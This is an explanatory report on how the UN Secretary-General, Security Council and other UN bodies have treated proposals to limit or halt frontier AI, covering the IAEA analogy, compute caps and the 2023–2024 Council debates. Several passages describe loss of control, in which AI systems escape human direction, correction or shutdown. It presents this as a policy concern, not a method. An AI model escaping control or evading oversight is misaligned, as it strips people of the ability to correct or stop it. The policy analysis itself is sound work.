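# The UN Secretary-General and UN bodies on halting or limiting frontier AI

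## What UN bodies can do, and what counts as limiting AI development

Since 2023, people at the United Nations have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity and what governments should do about it. Secretary-General António Guterres has warned of the danger and backed an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. The Security Council has debated AI several times. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among all member states.

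Much of the argument depends on the difference between limiting AI's use and limiting its development, which speakers often leave unclear. A limit on use prohibits doing certain things with AI, such as letting a weapon choose its targets on its own. A limit on development restricts building or training more capable AI, however it is later used. A government can support limits on use while opposing limits on development.

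Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, as opposed to software built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may not be there now, so anyone drafting a rule for frontier AI needs a way to identify which systems it covers.

Drafters often define limits in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. To calculate it, multiply the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the seconds of training. Twenty thousand chips that each manage 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, running for 100 days, perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. A compute cap would limit that total. Such a cap is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able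 to do. But training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system toward harm. A ban on harmful uses applies to users, so it would not restrain a system that nobody controls. Such a system could also do damage from inside its developer's data centre, before any customer has used it. People who fear loss of control therefore tend to want rules that apply during training.

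### Who speaks for the UN, and with what force

The Secretary-General is the UN's most prominent voice but cannot compel any government to do anything. *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", who may not take instructions from any government. Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to bring before the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security", but the Council has no duty to act on it. The Secretary-General can also try to persuade governments through speeches and an annual report, and can convene expert groups such as the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members Guterres brought together in 2023.

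What Guterres has urged on AI does not bind the next Secretary-General. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, and the Council had still not settled on a successor after ten straw polls, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

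Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The United Nations Charter lets them discuss almost anything there, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and the Assembly must refer any peace and security question that calls for action to the Security Council. The Assembly has more power over the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget, commissions studies and sets up new bodies, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that it created by resolution.

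The Assembly can also call for a treaty. The preamble of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated in the 1960s, cites Assembly resolutions asking for such an agreement. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Even states that voted in the Assembly for an AI treaty would not be bound until they had negotiated a text and ratified it.

Only the Security Council can issue orders. It has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree "to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Chapter VII sets out the strongest of these. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it may ask the parties for provisional measures, cut off trade and communications, and, if that fails, use armed force. Each such decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto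 it.

Procedural decisions also need nine votes but are exempt from the veto. The Council can therefore debate AI over a permanent member's objection, but it cannot order anything that a permanent member votes against. Most companies that train frontier AI are American or Chinese, so the United States and China, whose firms a binding limit would affect most, could each veto it.

A presidential statement is a step between a debate and a binding resolution. The Council's president reads it out on behalf of all the members, who agree on it by consensus, and it is not legally binding, according to CFR Education's *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, a teaching guide to the Council. Sievers and Daws qualify this in *Update Website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, writing that the legal force of a Council decision depends on its content, not on whether it is a resolution, a statement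 or a letter. By the same reasoning, a resolution that only "encourages" states to do something does not oblige them to do it. Speeches by the fifteen ambassadors in a debate express national positions and do not establish a position of the Council.

The Security Council has the legal power to order a country to stop developing a technology, and it has ordered individual countries, including Iran, to stop nuclear work. Resolution 1696, passed by 14 votes to 1 on 31 July 2006, demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, including research and development. Iran had maintained that no outsider had the right to stop a domestic nuclear programme, but the Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006) argues that the resolution undermined this legal position. The Council was acting against a state without a veto, after years of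 work by inspectors, and with no permanent member opposed. A demand that the United States or China stop training AI models would meet none of those conditions.

The expert bodies, the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel, can only publish findings and recommendations, and no government has to respond to them. If the Panel's 40 experts wrote that AI development should slow down, they would be giving their opinion under a UN mandate. It would become a UN recommendation only if the Assembly or the Council adopted it.

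### Five positions a body can take

Requests about AI range from minor to drastic. They fall into five positions, listed here by how much each would restrict building more capable systems, with an invented example of each.

1. Warning of a risk: "Advanced AI may one day escape human control, and governments should take the possibility seriously."
2. Asking for common tests, standards and incident reports: "Every developer should run the same safety tests and report serious accidents to an international office within three days."
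3. Asking for a ban on certain uses: "No state may let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon."
4. Asking for licensing, or for a slowdown when a danger sign appears: "A developer must stop training if outside testers find that the model can copy itself onto other people's computers."
5. Asking for a halt or a compute cap now: "No one may train a model with more than 10^26 operations until governments agree that it is safe."

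Licensing rules, conditional halts and compute caps limit AI development, but warnings, testing and reporting requirements, and bans on uses do not. Suppose a company trains the most capable model in the world, keeps it on its own premises, harms nobody and files every report on time. It may have ignored a warning, but it has met the testing and reporting requirements and broken no ban on uses. It would still breach a licensing rule if it trained without permission, a conditional halt if it continued past the danger sign, and a compute cap if it exceeded the ceiling.

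Some measures are hard to classify as limits on AI development. A licence required only to release a model leaves training unrestricted, so it limits development weakly, through lost sales. A common safety test is only a reporting duty unless a rule also bars further training of models that fail. Red lines, the uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright, limit development in some cases but not others. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons restricts use, whereas a ban on AI being able to replicate itself restricts what a model can do, and a developer can comply only by not building such a model.

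The order also does not measure how ambitious a proposal is in other respects. A worldwide treaty against autonomous weapons would be a large achievement in arms control, but it would not stop AI companies from training larger models.

Speakers at the UN often ask for "guardrails", a word that fits any of the middle three positions. It implies a rule, which goes beyond a warning, but it also implies that development continues, which stops short of a halt. Three delegates could vote for the invented sentence "Governments must put guardrails on frontier AI before it is too late" while wanting different things: shared safety tests, a ban on autonomous weapons, and an office with the power to stop a training run. The first two delegates may firmly oppose the office. To know what a speaker has endorsed, a reader needs to know what the rule would forbid and when it would apply, and many UN texts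 include neither detail.

### How the IAEA works

"An IAEA for AI" is open to the same confusion, because people credit the nuclear agency with powers that it does not have.

The IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force in 1957, gives the agency two tasks. The first is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity by helping states with research, equipment, training and the exchange of information. The second is to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses this help for a military purpose. Inspection began as a condition of receiving the help.

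The IAEA inspects under safeguards agreements that it signs with individual states. The 1972 model text for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bases the system on bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into areas, records how much uranium and plutonium enters and leaves each one, and reports the figures. Inspectors then take their own measurements, with containment (such as seals) and surveillance as a backup. If an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should hold 90. If the inspectors measure 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error can explain it. The aim is "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities to weapons, so that the risk of early discovery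 deters states from trying. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

The agency has little power to stop anything. Under its model rules from the 1960s, it may ask a state to halt the construction or operation of a nuclear plant only if its Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, explicitly decides to do so. Inspectors may not run a plant or give orders to its staff. The 1972 text requires the agency to avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the State". The Statute does give the agency powers close to licensing. It may approve the designs of facilities, and may require a state to hand over surplus plutonium or enriched uranium so that no stockpile builds up. But those powers apply only to projects that the agency supports or arrangements for which the parties have requested safeguards,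 and only as far as they are relevant to each.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board itself can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials back, and the agency can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. The Security Council decides on any harsher measures.

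Iran's case shows how much depends on that last step. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council demanded that it suspend enrichment and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes make Council action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspection had already broken down. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of them, and the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

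### Where the limits on nuclear weapons come from

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), not the IAEA's Statute, contains the promise by Iran and most other countries not to build nuclear weapons. States began signing the treaty in 1968, eleven years after the agency opened. In Article II, the states without nuclear weapons undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. In Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that undertaking. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and has no power to ask states to join. For more than a decade after it opened, the agency had no general ban to verify, and its inspectors covered only the material and plants that it had helped supply or that governments chose to submit. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, still have safeguards only on particular items, according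 to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not generally limit nuclear development. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state may master most of the technology needed for a bomb if it accepts safeguards and does not build one. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, and promise in return only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

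A faithful copy of the NPT for AI would thus forbid certain weapons or other products and guarantee every country's right to train more capable models. On the scale of five positions, it would be close to a ban on certain uses, and it would include no equivalent of a compute cap. It would also be harder to police than the NPT. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium in amounts that inspectors can weigh, whereas the same general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. That is a reason to control the training of such models instead of their uses, but doing so would go beyond the nuclear precedent. An agency founded on the 1957 Statute alone would promote AI and inspect what governments agreed to show it. Any ceiling on development would have to come from a separate treaty or from the Security Council.

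## 2023: Guterres's warnings and the idea of an agency like the IAEA

Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA at a press conference in New York on 12 June 2023. The press conference was held to launch a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech online, and only a few sentences of his opening statement were about AI. He said alarm bells over generative AI, which produces text and images on request, were "loudest from the developers who designed it", according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He added that scientists and experts had called AI an "existential threat to humanity on a par with" nuclear war.

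### What Guterres relayed and what he asserted

In the line about nuclear war, Guterres was reporting other people's opinion. He added that "we must take those warnings seriously", and then said that generative AI must not distract anyone from the harm that lies and hatred online were already doing. The United Nations press release from that day, *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), has the same emphasis.

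The experts were hundreds of AI scientists and executives who had recently signed a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in Massoud, 2023, *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*) and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order of priority. Guterres's paraphrase, "on a par", is stronger than the original, since a person can want governments to work on both AI and nuclear war without thinking the dangers equally large.

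Some newspapers then presented the experts' warning as Guterres's own. Massoud's report opens with Guterres warning that AI threatens humanity as nuclear war does. Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) does the same, though it mentions that he was citing experts, and adds that the UN was considering setting up a watchdog agency. But Guterres had told reporters that UN officials could not set one up. A Reuters story, which ran as Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), reported more carefully that he had backed a proposal by some AI executives and that only member states could carry it out.

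Guterres gave his own opinion when an Al Jazeera reporter asked him to weigh the risks of AI against the hope that it might cure cancer. He said the opportunities were "immense", but AI had a serious problem, "the possible removal of human agency", which he considered the central question. He warned that everyone had to make sure AI did not create "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He gave no probability or date for such a loss of control, and he did not say that humanity might die out.

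He also said it was "practically impossible" to write a regulatory framework that settles everything for good in a field that moves so quickly. He thought governments could agree on some red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human agency. That ban, a limit on how AI is used, was the only binding rule on AI he asked for that day. For most other matters he expected "soft law", meaning norms and codes of conduct that companies, governments and civil society keep revising together.

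Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked Guterres whether the UN would bring world leaders together on AI. He replied that he could himself appoint a scientific advisory board and, later in the year, an advisory body on AI. He added that he "would be favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA if member states took the initiative. Pressed for details, he said that "only Member States can create it". He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" which, "even if limited", had some regulatory functions. He did not say which of those functions an AI agency should have.

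### The question about a pause

In the last question of the press conference, a reporter asked Guterres whether he supported a pause. The reporter said some technology executives had called for one so that scientists and policymakers could assess where AI was going. The reporter did not name a document, but the description fits the open letter of March 2023, which Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to VOA Africa, it also said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

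"I think a pause can be an interesting idea," Guterres answered, "but I don't think a pause will solve the problem." He said people had seen pauses after which "everything goes on the same". He wanted to press ahead with the other mechanisms he had been describing, regardless of a pause's merits.

Guterres neither endorsed nor rejected the proposal. His objection overlooks the signatories' request that the labs spend the six months developing safety protocols and systems of governance, though it is a fair objection to a pause in which nobody does that work. He returned to the subject of pauses in 2026.

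His office had said even less in March. The day after Perrigo's story, reporters asked his spokesman about a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffy jacket and about possible new UN posts for AI, but nobody at the briefing mentioned the letter. According to the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, the spokesman spoke of meetings that would produce "accepted guidelines" against abuse of the technology.

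### OpenAI's version of the agency

Scholars had compared AI governance with the IAEA before any company did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the agency as a model go back to 2019. But the proposal in the news in June 2023 came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently attended a meeting of Guterres's senior managers. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also supported the idea.

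On 22 May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, about future AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. They proposed "something like an IAEA" to oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them and under what security. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three wanted no such burdens on projects below the threshold, and said the authority should concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

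OpenAI also suggested a stronger measure, in which governments could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. If the limit were a doubling on an agreed test, a company that had doubled its score by August would have to wait until January to go further, even if its model was harmless. Licensing large models, which Altman had separately advocated, as Quartz reported, would also limit development. OpenAI did not support stopping development altogether, arguing that a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

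On 12 June, Guterres took up the comparison with the IAEA but left out nearly all the specifics. He did not mention inspections, audits, thresholds, the tracking of computing power or a limit on growth, though his phrase "some regulatory functions" might include any of them. The AI company whose idea he welcomed had thus raised more specific limits on development in public than he did.

### The Security Council speech and the policy briefs

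On 18 July 2023, the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI, where members set out their national positions and Guterres described the agency more fully. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls by some member states for "a new United Nations entity" and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models for it.

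These institutions have very different powers. The climate panel summarises published research but doesn't inspect anything or make rules. The aviation organisation sets technical standards for national authorities to apply to airlines and airports, and it audits how well they do so. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. A government could support copying one of the three and strongly oppose copying another, so the list left open how much power the new entity would have.

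Guterres left the proposed body's tasks almost as open. It would help countries make the most of AI's benefits, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments that lack it, and could support joint research on AI tools for development. The phrase about monitoring goes further than anything he had said in June, because a body that administers a monitoring system has to look at what companies or states are doing. States would have to agree on what it would monitor and whether it could forbid anything. Guterres mentioned no licence, threshold or ceiling, and he closed by calling for "a race to develop AI for good".

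Guterres was more specific about weapons. He wanted states to agree to two limits on the use of AI: a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and an agreement that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

He published policy briefs that year to prepare for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in 2024, and two of them discuss AI at some length. The first, a May 2023 brief on a proposed Global Digital Compact, says companies are "racing to bring AI technology to the marketplace" before anyone has fully assessed the consequences. It calls industry self-regulation insufficient and proposes a joint research effort on safe AI, an advisory body, industry guidelines, more transparency, and possible prohibitions on applications that human rights law cannot justify. It also asks states to consider making companies spend a minimum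 share of their AI investment on governance and on aligning systems with human values. Such a rule would make development more expensive without restricting what anyone could build. The brief does not propose an agency for AI.

By July the idea of an agency had reached *A New Agenda for Peace*, the United Nations brief on security. The brief calls on states to draw on the experience of the same three organisations and find an approach that suits AI, including the "possible creation of a new global body" to reduce AI's risks to peace and security and put its benefits to use. This proposal appears only in the main text, whereas the ban on autonomous weapons has its own formal recommendation and a deadline. The formal recommendations that follow the proposal cover only national strategies, norms for military AI and a framework on counter-terrorism. The norms would apply to the design and development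 of AI as well as its use, which brings them closer to a limit on development, though only for military applications.

### The argument from nuclear energy

Guterres never explained why a nuclear agency should be a good model for AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that nobody who called for such an AI agency in 2023 offered a substantive proposal, and sets out to provide one. The argument, as pieced together from that paper and others, needs five premises.

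1. Frontier AI could do harm on a scale that no country can contain alone, and governments recognise this.
2. Building it takes physical inputs that outsiders can count and watch, as building a bomb does.
3. Governments can make the owners of those inputs admit inspectors.
4. Governments have agreed on a rule for the inspectors to check.
5. The IAEA has done its own job well enough to be worth copying.

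If all five hold, an international agency should inspect frontier AI. Critics have attacked every one.

When states founded the IAEA, everyone knew from Hiroshima how dangerous nuclear weapons were. No such event has settled opinion about the dangers of AI, a difference Hatz finds throughout the literature. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that safety tests will supply evidence where scientists still disagree. This shows at most that governments will agree to testing, and getting them to accept restraint may take more. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from other states.

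Belfield argues that making an AI model is heavy industry, even though the finished model is software. This is a reply to critics who say that inspectors cannot weigh software as they can fissile material. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A run 10,000 times larger, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Such a site would be hard to keep secret. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item.

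Inspectors could also check how a company uses its chips. In a scheme that Belfield takes from Shavit, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random. A chip in use for an undeclared training run will return the answer late. To protect the company's secrets, the scheme shows the auditor that the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

The comparison with nuclear material still fails in two ways. First, chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them at a border as they can uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point and adds that chips do the processing, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. Second, training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with access can copy without the physical constraints that apply to plutonium,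 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Guterres made a similar point to the Council when he said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

Belfield's reply therefore holds for training but not for what happens to the model afterwards. It also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous data centres, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case. An agency based on this reply would have to act before a model exists, which pushes its design toward limits on development, a step Guterres did not take.

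Private companies lead in AI to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies, as Guterres also told the Council. This is less of an obstacle to an agency like the IAEA than it may seem. The IAEA signs its agreements with states, but private firms run many nuclear power stations, and their governments answer for them to the agency. Belfield expects a frontier regime to cover only five to ten companies, and suggests that governments let a firm collect large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. That depends on whether governments want to do so. Belfield was writing in September 2024 and counted on an American executive order that made companies report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

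The IAEA's inspectors check a promise that most states made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has made such a promise about frontier AI. Defenders of a similar agency for AI can reply that the IAEA opened long before that treaty existed. Belfield proposes to fill the treaty gap with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that meet the agency's safety standards may import the best chips. The agreement would copy the nuclear bargain, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes as states accepting safeguards in exchange for access to civilian technology.

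The bargain puts pressure on countries that need to buy chips. It puts much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and would put much less on China if it learned to make its own. Those two countries train most frontier models. An agency also could not enforce the import rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that in the nuclear field, states, not the IAEA, apply export controls, alone or in groups.

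Belfield disputes the view of some critics that the IAEA is a failure, citing assessments that credit it with building consensus on safeguards and detecting breaches, and pointing out that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power plants, and expanded later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the agency highly for grounding its findings in physical measurement. But the most intrusive inspections require an additional agreement that a state may decline, so the states of most concern can avoid them. In Iran, inspectors found breaches but could not make the state comply.

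On balance, the analogy is a decent argument for inspecting large data centres if the United States and China consent, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Hatz reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. Most of the literature holds that nobody should copy the IAEA directly, but the comparison can still help governments avoid approaches that failed, and it can make bold proposals respectable.

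One of those proposals, the Baruch Plan, went much further than the IAEA. The United States put it to the UN after the Second World War. Countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Applied to AI, this would mean that no company or country could train a frontier model on its own. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The plan would have truly limited nuclear development, but the model Guterres chose in 2023 was the IAEA, which states created after the plan failed and whose first task is to spread nuclear technology.

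Later writers have used the analogy for opposite purposes. Belfield's proposed agency "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development" and would promote it, in keeping with the IAEA's founding purpose. National regulators could still refuse permission for a risky training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), whose subtitle is *Building the Pause Button*, treats the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for a binding regime that could stop AI training. Someone who supports "an IAEA for AI" could mean either kind of body, and Guterres did not tell the Council which he meant.

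### The agency and the word "existential" after July 2023

In October 2023 Guterres launched the Advisory Body, the part of the plan he could carry out alone. Its members served in a personal capacity, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In 2024 the body stopped short of recommending an agency. The General Assembly then created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, neither of which can inspect data centres. The Panel most resembles the climate science body, one of the three models Guterres had named to the Council.

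Proposals for such an agency continued outside the UN. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a plan Robinson published in 2025 for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The UN would convene the agency, and the United States and China would start negotiating at once so that a first version could open by 2028.

Guterres used the word "existential" about AI in three texts in 2023, each time attributing it to others, although that June's headlines suggest a broader use. In the May brief, the word appears in another advisory board's recommendation for a fund to research "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution". At the June press conference, he attributed it to experts. In July he told the Council that AI's creators "themselves have warned" of potentially catastrophic and existential risks, and added in his own voice that failing to act on them would be a dereliction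 of duty. His most sweeping statement of his own is in *A New Agenda for Peace*, which calls the possibility of global devastation "tangible and increasing". It lists nuclear weapons, climate change, disease and war as causes, "or even technology run amok", and does not single out AI.

He has also warned that the spread of AI multiplies the threat of nuclear war and that humanity is "on a knife's edge", according to NukeWatch's *Guterres warns humanity on 'knife's edge' as AI raises nuclear war threat*. Human extinction is a possible outcome here too, but nuclear weapons would cause it. A government could therefore act on this warning by keeping AI away from launch decisions, as he had urged the Council in 2023, while still letting its companies train larger models.

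## Security Council debates on AI, July 2023 to September 2025

Guterres presented his idea for a new UN entity to the Security Council on 18 July 2023, and all fifteen members gave speeches. The Council had held two more formal meetings on AI by the end of September 2025. Governments used the meetings to say what they feared and wanted, and several argued that the Council should leave the subject to others.

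### July 2023: testing, extinction and a pause button

Britain made a meeting on AI one of the main events of its month-long Council presidency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he argued that AI would affect the Council's work. He said it could upset strategic stability and help states and armed groups seek weapons of mass destruction, and was already changing how fast and how far disinformation spreads. He wanted governments to start shaping common rules, and announced a summit on AI safety in Britain that autumn.

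Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI's development to private companies alone. He compared the industry to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it, so dangerous uses and hidden faults come to light afterwards. Clark proposed testing as the remedy, but said there were no agreed standards for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety. Without them, he said, companies would always know more than the governments trying to hold them accountable. He also raised a question about limits on development, which he left open, when he asked what kinds of artificial expert society should allow companies to create.

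Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In his view, current systems understood nothing but might still exploit human weaknesses, and nobody had yet given a future superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. He said finding a solution might take decades. He asked for human control over weapons, especially nuclear ones, and for a Council working group of experts on AI, but he did not ask for development to wait. No member took up the working group proposal in the speeches that followed.

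China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest to discussing a halt. In the record's English translation, he said governments should strengthen the testing of AI over its whole life cycle, so that humankind "has the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He asked for the ability to pause AI but did not ask anyone to do so. Either an off switch on a finished product or a law that lets a government suspend a training run would meet his request. Zhang did not say who should have this ability or what would count as a critical moment.

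Zhang then said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". This sentence has received less attention than the one before it, though it concerns development more directly. No other permanent member spoke that day about AI that companies should not build. Zhang was only advising companies, however, and he proposed no test of what is too risky and no penalty. Although he was willing to talk about humanity restraining AI, he said in the same speech that China would continue to prioritise development, and he accused certain developed countries of maliciously obstructing the technological progress of others. He did not name them, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the previous October.

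The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described voluntary guidelines for companies and a proposed declaration on military AI. He was open to the Council discussing "when and how to take action" against governments or groups that misuse AI. France wanted rules for autonomous weapons, and neither country mentioned slowing AI development.

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy said the choice of the Security Council for this discussion was "not obvious to us". He said that far more was unknown than known about AI, and that experts would probably need years to establish the risks. He had put the question to a chatbot, which answered that AI can pose certain threats to international peace and security and listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy then told the Council that the link between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence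 agreed with him, although the answer he had read out supports the link. He was firmest in opposing "supranational oversight bodies for AI", a position that would rule out an inspectorate with powers over states.

Mozambique was the only elected member whose proposal included a trigger for action. Its deputy foreign minister said that if "credible evidence emerges" that AI poses an existential risk, governments must negotiate a treaty "to govern and monitor its use". Unlike a conditional halt, the proposal would respond to such evidence with negotiations, and the resulting treaty would govern AI's use. He did not say what evidence would suffice, although he had just told the Council that some models already exceeded their creators' understanding and control.

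Other elected members touched on development in passing:

- Gabon wanted "greater control over the development of new technologies", through a UN regulatory framework.
- Ecuador asked for a legally binding framework, but said the question "cannot be whether or not we support the development" of AI, which would go on at breakneck speed regardless.
- Ghana observed that without global consensus it would be difficult to limit the technology's growth.
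- The United Arab Emirates warned against rigid rules, which it thought would hurt research in emerging economies most.

No speaker mentioned the open letter from four months earlier that had asked AI labs for a six-month pause. The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes, and nobody put forward a text.

### December 2024: the American meeting

Over the next year and a half the Council adopted one relevant text, a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 on science, technology and innovation, which Switzerland drafted. It committed members to consider scientific advances more systematically, especially their effects on peace and security, but imposed no restrictions. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists only this statement and the records of two meetings as Council documents on AI up to August 2025.

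The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024 as one of the main events of its Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, a month before the Biden administration left office. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), Blinken called for "rules of the road" and listed US efforts so far: American companies had promised to watermark AI-generated content and protect their models from hackers, the G7 had turned those promises into a code of conduct, and a new network of government safety institutes was writing shared tests. He urged the Council to condemn malicious uses of AI.

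Blinken then said the Council should use its collective power "to help set, update, and eventually enforce international norms on AI". No permanent member went further than this toward giving the Council a role in any of the three meetings. The United States was offering to discuss enforcement even though its companies had the most to lose from it. But the norms he had listed dealt with testing, labelling, human rights and military conduct, and none of them limited the size of the models a company could train.

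The two scientists the Americans invited gave the Council little reason to consider more. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He said the systems of 2024 did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not really reason or plan. He expected AI to surpass human intellect within a decade or two, but said those later systems "will do our bidding and remain under our control" because guardrails would shape their behaviour as inviolable laws would shape a person's. This reassurance depends entirely on the guardrails, and LeCun did not explain how engineers would build them. He also asked governments to ensure that regulation did not hinder open-source models, which Meta was giving away.

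Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted governments to treat AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as something to regulate. She was concerned that a few large companies and countries did most of the research. To broaden participation, she proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool money and expertise and set norms for responsible development.

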